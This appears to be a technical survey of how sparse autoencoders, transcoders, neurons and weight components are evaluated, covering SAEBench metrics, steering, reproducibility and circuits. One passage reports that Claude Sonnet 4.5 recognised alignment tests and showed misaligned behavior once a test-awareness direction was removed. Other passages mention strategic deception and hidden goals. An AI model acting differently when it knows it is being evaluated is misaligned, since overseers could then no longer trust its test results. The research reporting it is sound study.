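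The probe accuracies are for balanced data, where half of the examples have the concept. B's best single latent for "blue" fires on a third of the blue inputs and on nothing else, so its accuracy is (1/3 + 1) / 2, or 67%. For "blue square", the negatives are spread evenly over the other eight pairs. A's "blue" latent fires on every blue square but also on two of those eight pairs, so its accuracy is (1 + 6/8) / 2, or 87.5%. The gaps close if the probes can use more latents, since A needs two latents to detect blue squares perfectly and B needs three to detect blue.

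Adding B's "blue square" latent to a red circle brings in a second shape along with the second color. A researcher who knows that the input is a red circle could swap "red circle" for "blue circle" instead, but each shape needs its own swap. B's "blue square" direction is the rescaled sum of A's "blue" and "square" directions, so a meta-SAE could split it into those two.

Which dictionary wins at probing depends on the list of concepts. If a share p of the tasks concern a single property and the rest concern pairs, the average accuracies are

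$$\text{A: } 0.875 + 0.125\,p, \qquad \text{B: } 1 - 0.333\,p$$

A wins if more than about 27% of the tasks concern single properties. Whoever writes the list therefore picks the winner, even with perfect labels and no measurement error. (B's perfect reconstruction depends on the colors and shapes having fixed strengths. If the strengths varied independently, one latent per input would no longer be enough.)

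### Matryoshka SAEs and the rest

The metrics also rank real SAEs differently in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues report that, among Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. But Matryoshka SAEs came fifth out of seven designs on loss recovered at an L0 below 100.

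The lead on five of eight metrics is less solid than it looks. In an online summary, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" on sparse probing, and Chanin has since advised against using SCR and TPP at all. Nested training is meant to prevent absorption, so a good absorption score shows that the design works as intended but not that it is better in general. That leaves RAVEL as the main independent evidence. The advantage may also shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. It often disappears at an L0 above 200, and for SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M.

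The ranking of P-anneal and Gated SAEs also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs, which have a separate gate for switching latents on, recover more of the loss, but P-anneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty changes during training, are consistently better at avoiding absorption.

Even the training recipe can reverse a result. In the first release of SAEBench, basic ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption, but they had the most after Karvonen and colleagues switched to a newer recipe. They attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents, which never fire. A dictionary with many dead latents is effectively smaller, and smaller dictionaries have less absorption.

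The table shows what happens to the scores as dictionaries grow or become less sparse.

| Change | Gets better | Gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| From 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Loss recovered, automated interpretability | Absorption for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka), SCR for most designs |
| From a low to a high L0 | Loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP, absorption | Often automated interpretability |

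Sparse probing and SCR tend to do best at a moderate L0, while TPP and RAVEL do best at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Increasing the dictionary size is like moving from A to B in the example, because general concepts such as "blue" are spread over more latents. All sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger dictionaries may also have been less fully trained.

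The choice of training data can also make the metrics disagree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs either on random activation vectors or on vectors chosen to lie as far apart as possible. Random selection gave better loss recovered, but the spread-out selection gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons. The spread-out selection favors unusually long vectors (19–29% longer than average in Gemma-2-2B), so these SAEs probably train less on the typical vectors that dominate the average loss.

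### Do describable latents steer better?

People who steer with SAEs usually choose latents by their descriptions, which makes sense only if latents with good descriptions also have useful effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether this holds on 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, spanning five designs and six levels of L0 on three language models. They scored descriptions with SAEBench and steering with *AxBench*'s method, using 100 latents from each SAE.

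They then compared the SAEs in pairs. If C is the number of pairs in which the SAE with the better description score also steers better, and D the number in which it steers worse, then (ignoring ties) Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so the SAE with the better descriptions was also better at steering about 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The relation was much closer for sparse dictionaries:

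| L0 | τ | Pairs in which the two scores agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs come from three different language models, so part of the agreement may reflect differences between the models. Some of the correlation also comes from how the scores are defined, because the steering judge checks for a concept taken from the latent's description. A wrong description therefore lowers both scores, which makes a correlation of 0.298 look even weaker.

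Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose latents by their effect. They amplify a latent and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}}), \qquad C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j$$

The candidates are latents with a large change in either direction. Selecting from them raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for Arad and colleagues' output score. The procedure tries several groups of latents and keeps the one that steers best, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best group.

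The paper claims that the link between descriptions and steering vanishes after this selection, based on a τ of −0.069 between description scores and the percentage gain in steering score from selection. Good descriptions could still predict good steering after selection, because a larger percentage gain doesn't always mean a higher final score. For example, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200% and the second gains 100%, but the second still steers better.

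The relation is also weak across individual latents. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) steered Pythia-70M with 300 latents from a TopK SAE, on three prompts each, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.060 between description score and steering success. They used the same strength for every latent, and only 6.3% of the attempts succeeded, which left little variation in success to predict. Many of these latents might have worked at another strength.

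Adding a penalty on the SAE's squared weights raised the correlation to 0.144 and the success rate to 13.0%, while the description scores stayed about the same. However, only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE received a usable description, and Jedryszek and Crook steered only with those. If the other 115 all counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0%. The penalty seems to have changed something that description scores don't capture, but it probably less than doubled the success rate.

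### The same reconstruction from different latents

If an SAE's latents correspond to something in the model, retraining the SAE from a different random start should find most of them again. Good reconstruction does not guarantee this. Delisle and Tan prove that part of an activation vector can have many perfect reconstructions that use quite different latents.

Take vectors that all lie along one direction v, which is nearly true of the dominant part in models with massive activations. Choose a second direction u at right angles to v, and let two latents have the decoder directions

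$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

At θ = 60°, the u parts cancel and the two add up to exactly v, so the reconstruction is perfect. Another SAE could use a third direction, u′, in place of u and reconstruct the vectors just as well. The cosine similarity between a latent of the first SAE and one of the second is then cos²θ, or 0.25, far below the 0.7 that researchers usually require for a match. The similarity approaches zero as θ approaches 90°.

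Even with fixed decoder directions, different sets of latents can sometimes reconstruct the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two encoders with the same dictionary and the same limit on active latents can meet the same error bound but give different codes. For example, a dictionary containing all fifteen latents of A and B could reconstruct a blue square with "blue" and "square" or with "blue square" alone.

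Experiments also find that reconstruction settles before the latents do. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was close to the reference throughout, with only a modest gap at 5 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, these are the shares:

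| Training vectors | BatchTopK, 16,000 latents | ReLU, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

This experiment varies the amount of data, so it doesn't measure how well two fully trained SAEs with different random starts would agree. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries. The SAEs may therefore have started from the same random values, in which case some of the agreement was there before training.

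*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares training runs from different random starts. In short runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two runs' decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the baseline for random dictionaries. Longer training improved the agreement.

Agreement between runs would not prove that the latents are right. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Every run reached a similar kind of solution, with nearly perfect reconstruction. But the typical cosine similarity between a latent and the closest true feature was only 0.5–0.7, and no run recovered the full dictionary. However, these SAEs used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, which makes good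 reconstruction much easier.

### Which latents come back

The largest study of random starts, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), reports more encouraging results. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most latents reappeared either in almost every run or in almost none.

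Stable latents, the ones that recur, also do better on other measures. They get higher automated interpretability scores than unstable latents, and 4.5 times as many of them have a perfect score. Their descriptions more often mention phrases or grammatical roles, while those of unstable latents often mention fragments of words. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and the model's loss much more.

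This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's result that the latents whose removal did the most damage were often among the least reproducible. The results possibly differ because Delisle and Tan looked only at the top 50 latents, which the dominant direction strongly affects, while Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from each group.

Unstable latents may still be meaningful. Their directions together cover much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the SAEs divide the same region differently. This is quite weak evidence of shared structure, however, because the subspace has an effective size of around 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, and a random direction would have roughly 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large.

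Choosing reproducible latents does not seem to harm reconstruction much. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, the new dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs and had competitive SAEBench scores.

Changes to the training can also increase agreement between runs. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments, the weight penalty raised the share of live latents that appeared in all three runs from under 2% to about 35%. It also left about nine-tenths of the latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that training a smaller SAE would give most of the benefit. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between runs with another training method. It also warns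 that an earlier design appeared stable because every run had the same starting values, so such studies need to vary those too.

### Where the disagreements come from

The metrics differ in how much of the dictionary they cover, whether they measure what activates a latent or what the latent does, and how specific their concepts are.

| Metric | What the score covers | Activations or effects | Source of the concepts |
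|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The sum of all latents | Effects | None |
| Automated interpretability | One latent at a time | Activations | The latents themselves |
| Sparse probing | The best k latents for a concept | Activations | Benchmark labels |
| *AxBench* steering | One latent at a time | Effects | Descriptions of latents |
| RAVEL | A trained selection of latents | Both | Benchmark labels |
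| SCR and TPP | A fixed number of latents | Both | Benchmark labels |
| Meta-SAE | One decoder direction at a time | Directions only | A smaller dictionary |

**Some metrics score the whole dictionary, while others score individual latents.** Adding a thousand rare latents with clear meanings could raise the average description score noticeably and leave loss recovered almost unchanged. The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs improves many individual latents but makes their combined reconstruction slightly worse, much as the penalty on decomposable latents did.

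Some metrics test when an SAE latent activates, which depends on its encoder direction, and others test its effects, which depend on its decoder direction. One direction can be good while the other is poor, and such mismatches could account for much of the weak correlation in Wang and colleagues' study.

Differences in **how specific the concepts are** fully explain the opposite probing results in the colored-shapes example, and probably explain much of what happens as real dictionaries grow. One can test for this by increasing k, the number of latents the probe uses. If the better dictionary's lead disappears with a few more latents, the other dictionary had the information in smaller or larger pieces. If the lead remains, the other dictionary more likely lost the information.

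Noise matters most when the dictionaries are similar, as in Chanin's audit, where the metrics hardly agreed on how to rank four variants of one design. When two close scores disagree, it therefore makes sense to repeat the evaluation before looking for a deeper reason.

### Should the scores be combined?

Karvonen and colleagues decided against a single SAEBench score because it would require arbitrary weights. Differences in scale add to the problem. Suppose one SAE has a loss recovered of 0.99 and an SCR score of 0.20, and another has 0.97 and 0.30. A plain average favors the second, 0.635 to 0.595. But the second SAE leaves 0.03 of the loss gap unrecovered, three times as much as the first. This difference barely affects the average because nearly all loss-recovered scores are close to 1.

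Rescaling every metric to the same spread would create a different problem. If the SAEs hardly differ on a metric, most of its spread is noise, and rescaling gives that noise the same weight as a real difference on another metric.

Anyone who has to pick one SAE must decide how much weight to give each metric. "Best on five of eight metrics" is also a combined score, which weights the metrics equally and ignores the size of each lead. It also counts SCR and TPP separately, although they are closely related. Leaving out an overall score lets readers choose the weights based on what they need the SAE for.

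Combining scores is easier to defend when they all describe one use. *AxBench*'s harmonic mean makes sense because a steered reply has to include the concept, follow the instruction and be fluent at the same time. The eight SAEBench scores don't describe a single use in this way.

If one SAE is at least as good on every metric and clearly better on one, it wins under any sensible weighting. Otherwise, a paper can report which weightings favor each SAE, as with the 27% threshold for the colored shapes. With more metrics, one can try many random sets of weights, as Yang and colleagues did for the side effects of steering.

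### Judging dictionaries by what they are good for

Another response is to test whether dictionaries help with a real task instead of ranking them by general scores. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a broader case for this approach, based on the interpretability team's work on SAEs in 2024.

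The team developed designs that recovered more of the loss at a given sparsity, but could not say how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but the team considered it unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. The team now thinks it would have learned faster from what it calls proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on current models that stand in for a goal with future ones. These differ from the proxy metrics above. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal.

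In one such task, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Probes on SAE latents generalized worse than ordinary linear probes, although the team had expected them to generalize better. This result and parallel work led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

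In a second example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in a set of existing alignment tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, misaligned behavior appeared at a rate of about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, which the researchers could not have learned from loss recovered scores.

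The argument against relying on loss recovered is convincing, but tasks have problems of their own:

- **A task can also be a poor stand-in.** Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but sees this as its main risk, since the more researchers optimize for a task, the further it may drift from the goal. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways in which the two could come apart, and to change the task when they do.
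- **A result depends on more than the dictionary.** Someone who had seen only Wang and colleagues' steering scores from before they chose latents by effect would have blamed the dictionaries.
- **Tasks can disagree too.** SAEs do poorly as general classifiers and better at generating hypotheses, so a ranking by tasks still depends on which tasks are on the list, just as a ranking by probing depends on the concepts.

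Most of the team's evidence also compares SAEs with other methods. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to use an SAE at all, but it helps little in choosing between two SAEs. General metrics are still useful for that choice, especially for finding out why a dictionary failed at a task.

A more basic objection is that demanding early practical results could discourage deep scientific work. One commenter on the post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding networks, arguing that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. It also points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. In an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue open-ended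 science, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. The team also accepts tests of pure understanding as tasks, such as finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

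## Testing neurons, sparse dictionaries and weight components together

Most rankings so far compare SAEs with each other. But a researcher first has to decide whether to train an SAE at all, since every model already has neurons, and transcoders and weight components are also available. Researchers can't use the standard metrics to make this choice without some changes, because the metrics' designers mostly had SAEs in mind.

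### What every decomposition must provide

A battery can include any decomposition that provides three things:

- **A value to read on each token.** Sparse probing and automated interpretability need a number for how active each component is.
- **An effect to write or remove.** Steering and ablation need to know what changes in the model when the component's value changes.
- **A way to run the model on selected components.** Loss recovered and circuit tests depend on this.

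SAE latents and transcoder features have all three by design. Neurons have them too. In most current models the MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the MLP's input x:

$$a_i = \phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

Here g_i and u_i are the neuron's input vectors, φ is a nonlinearity and w_i is the neuron's fixed output vector. We read the neuron's activation a_i, and its effect is a_i w_i. To run the model on a selection of neurons, we ablate the others. When a_i is negative, the neuron writes in the direction opposite to w_i, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two components, one for each sign. They show that each component responds to roughly one input direction at strong activations.

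Weight components have two candidate values. Bushnaq and colleagues define a component's activation as

$$a_c = \lVert U_c \rVert\,(V_c \cdot x)$$

A component's activation measures how strongly it responds to the input, and it is rarely exactly zero. The alternative to using activation is causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 that a separate trained network predicts. An importance of 0 means that removing the component on this token should leave the model's output unchanged. A component can have a high activation and a low importance if later parts of the model suppress its effect. A probe or a judge could therefore score the same component differently depending on which value is used, so a paper has to say which one it used.

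The effect of a weight component also depends on which matrix it belongs to. A component of an MLP's second matrix writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, as a neuron does. A component of the first matrix writes into the hidden layer, before the nonlinearity, so its effect on the residual stream depends on what else is active. Components of the attention layer's query and key matrices only change which earlier words the model attends to. One can steer with such components by scaling their weights instead of adding a vector. As a proof of concept for editing weights, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite a part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

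The table shows which metrics each kind of component can take as they stand.

| Metric | Neurons | SAE latents | Transcoder features | Weight components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Adapt: ablate most neurons first | Direct | Direct | Adapt: ablate unneeded components first |
| Automated interpretability | Adapt: split by sign | Direct | Direct | Adapt: choose importance or activation |
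| k-sparse probing | Direct | Direct | Direct | Adapt: choose importance or activation |
| Steering | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct for some matrices, otherwise scale the weights |
| RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Adapt: apply at the MLP | Direct | Adapt: apply at the MLP | Adapt: swap or ablate through the weights |
| Meta-SAE | Direct, on output vectors | Direct | Direct | Adapt: each component has two vectors |
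| Adversarial ablation | Adapt: choose which neurons to protect | Adapt: choose which active latents to protect | Same as for SAE latents | Direct |

All four kinds of decomposition can be compared on a single MLP. The neurons are its hidden layer, the transcoder predicts its output from its input, the SAE reconstructs its output, and the weight components are parts of its two or three weight matrices. SAEBench usually tests residual-stream SAEs, which have no counterpart among neurons. However, a single MLP adds only one term to the residual stream, so interventions there will probably have weaker effects for every method.

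### Loss recovered needs a budget

If we keep every neuron, the sum in the formula above equals the MLP's output, so the loss doesn't change and loss recovered is exactly 1, even if nobody understands any of the neurons. The full set of weight components has the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder term that makes the components sum exactly to the original matrix, and the loss hardly rises even without it.

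The score becomes informative when only a few components may stay. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats, which rises to 3.50 when we mean-ablate one MLP. These are invented results for its neurons and an SAE:

| Kept on each token | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 neurons | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 strongest neurons | 3.10 | 0.80 |
| 16 strongest neurons | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| 64 SAE latents | 3.05 | 0.90 |

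The neurons win if there is no limit, but at 64 active components the SAE does better.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks ("experts"), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%.

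Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on the scale. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, it would raise the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79 nats, which is equivalent to somewhere between 27% and 82% of the pretraining compute. Qwen's training curve is different, but the same increase could also represent a sizable part of what Qwen learned late in training.

Pruning alone doesn't always work this well. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. The neurons' advantage over transcoders on KL divergence depended on the trained linear correction, so a fair test would give every method one.

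### Three ways to count what is active

Matching budgets is harder when the components are of different types. Bushnaq and colleagues measure sparsity in three ways: active components per module (a transcoder or one weight matrix), active components per MLP output, and total active parameters.

Their model shows how far the counts can diverge. It has four layers, activation vectors with 768 entries and MLPs with 3,072 neurons. A per-layer transcoder feature has an encoder and a decoder vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. A weight component has one vector of 768 and one of 3,072, or 3,840 in total. A cross-layer feature has one encoder vector and a decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. If each module has 20 active components, the budgets are as follows (leaving out bias terms and averaging over layers):

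| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Weight components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active per module | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Active per MLP output | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Active parameters per layer | 30,720 | 53,760 | 153,600 |

The same decomposition into weight components is as sparse as the per-layer transcoder by the first count but five times less sparse by the last count. Neurons in this model would have the same budgets as the per-layer transcoder, because each neuron also has one input vector and one output vector of 768 numbers.

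Active components per MLP output is probably the best default count, because someone reading an explanation cares about how many components they have to understand. Counting parameters helps guard against methods that pack a lot of computation into each component. But it can exaggerate complexity, since a cross-layer feature with four decoder vectors may still express a single idea.

L0 also depends on the threshold for counting a component as active. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has about 10,000 live components in 24 matrices. On average, 205 of them have an importance above zero at a given position, and keeping only those gives a loss of 2.94 nats. Raising the threshold to 0.1 gives 2.95, and raising it to 0.5 gives 3.02. Using a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0 could therefore lower the reported L0 with almost no increase in loss.

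All three counts leave out the computation that decides which components are active. For a transcoder feature, this is mainly a dot product with its encoder vector. For weight components, a separate network predicts importance, and its computation can be much more complex. Two decompositions with the same number of active components may therefore differ in how much uncounted computation they use to select them.

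### Weight components and transcoders

As described under loss recovered, weight components raised the loss less than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by all three counts, but this advantage disappeared when their training objectives matched. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the intruder test to compare how coherent the components are.

Weight components did much better in this test when only importance values above 0.1 counted as active. They were then about as coherent as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, and more coherent than those of transcoders trained on the model's final output. So training a transcoder on the final output could close the gap in loss but made its features less coherent, a tradeoff that is visible only when both scores are compared.

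To test for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half to four times the usual number of weight components. The number of live components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. Nearly all transcoder features stayed alive as the dictionaries grew, and a separate geometric check indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting features.

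A stable number of components is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each component is a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some evidence that certain components took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Splitting weight components by the sign of their activation, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do with neurons, would at least let a judge see such cases.

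### Ablating components in the most damaging way

If a decomposition marks some components as unneeded on an input, removing them should not change the output. The usual test removes them all at once, which can miss components whose effects cancel. Suppose component A raises the score of the token "Paris" by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unneeded. But removing only B raises the score by 5, so anyone who edits B out of the model would get an unexpected result.

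Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to survive any combination of full and partial removals. They multiply each component by a mask m_c that can take any value between its importance g_c and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A component with an importance of 1 must stay intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be partly or fully removed. There are far too many combinations of removals to test them all, so an adversary searches for a damaging one. It starts with a set of masks and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the original model. It uses the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't tailor them to each text.

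| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model can still write text that makes some sense. At 160 steps or more, its predictions have almost nothing in common with the originals, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust at that level. They note that complete robustness may not be desirable. It is therefore unclear how many steps a good decomposition should withstand, but researchers can still compare methods at the same number of steps.

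To run this test on neurons, one could protect the k strongest and let the adversary scale the others by any factor between 0 and 1. Ordinary pruning is the special case in which every factor is 0. In SAEs and transcoders, inactive latents contribute nothing, so scaling them does no damage and the test would be too easy. One would have to mark some active latents as unneeded and let the adversary scale those. The adversary should also control a similar number of components in each decomposition, since more components give it more ways to do damage.

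### Circuits built from neurons

Neurons are the cheapest baseline, and several studies from 2026 find that they do better than the field had assumed. Arora and colleagues built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Their measure m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms (before the softmax). Let C be the circuit, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with every candidate component mean-ablated. Then

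$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Faithfulness should be 1, meaning that the circuit alone performs as well as the model. Completeness should be 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit can do the task. (This checks the earlier definition of a complete circuit for one subset only, the whole circuit.)

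About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the text as two components. The neuron circuits were therefore as sparse as those built from SAE latents, even though the SAE circuits could include the unexplained reconstruction error as a component.

Earlier studies favored SAEs over neurons because of two choices of method. First, they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, although these have no nonlinearity of their own. Using the real neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the method for choosing components. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. It still left neurons somewhat less sparse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with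 linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. RelP improved the neuron circuits enough to close the gap, but it helped the SAE circuits only slightly or not at all.

So a ranking of decompositions can depend on how researchers choose the components. This result also covers only a narrow grammatical task. A circuit that preserves the difference between "have" and "has" doesn't need to preserve anything else about the model's predictions, so it can be much smaller than a set of neurons that keeps the overall loss low.

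### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons are already useful components, a transcoder might learn to copy them. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders for "neuron features", transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. These features typically account for about half of all feature activations in late layers, but are much rarer in early layers. Within the Gemma 3 family, their share in late layers rises from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

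Neuron features are also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and counted the features that both transcoders in a pair found. The table shows three of the dictionary sizes they tried on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
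| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Even the largest dictionary has only about 22,000 reproducible features, hardly more than the layer's 20,480 neurons when each sign counts separately.

Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each input entry affects each output entry. The cosine similarity to the MLP's Jacobian was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all its other features. The other features therefore seem to do little to help the transcoder mimic the MLP's response to small changes.

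But some of the other features may be poor because of how the transcoder was trained. In one of the two training setups, they stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. Starting the encoder at neuron directions instead raised the share of features that resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. The number of neuron features therefore depends partly on how the transcoder is trained.

Transcoders do have advantages over neurons. As described earlier, neurons are about as coherent as transcoder features when a judge sees only their strongest activations, but clearly less coherent across the whole range. Transcoders are also better at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "living room", using the best single component for each. The text that most strongly activated the chosen component contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder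 features and almost none of the neurons, even though the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988.

A neuron can therefore separate a small test set very well without representing the phrase, which is a serious weakness of sparse probing as a way to compare neurons with dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders they tested on the 113 probing datasets from the earlier study, but they warn that some of these neurons may also have represented something else. Every probing study could easily check for this by looking at a component's strongest activations in ordinary text.

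### What neurons respond to and what they write

Tigges and colleagues go further and argue that individual neurons are meaningful units of computation. They traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these roles into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons through experiments, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

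- **Detection.** A judge decided whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** They replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

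The detection result is the weakest evidence, because random text contains few near misses. Simulation is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures the activations that influence the model. It would also work for SAE latents, transcoder features and weight components. Here, though, the simulation test covers only strong activations, where neurons do best. Tigges and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because neurons have most of their influence when strongly active.

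Cammarata goes further in the companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neuron "poles" (one sign of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, a project Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to each. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

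*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

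The 1% figure includes only cases in which both concepts appear together, so it excludes a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. This is another reason to treat the two signs separately.

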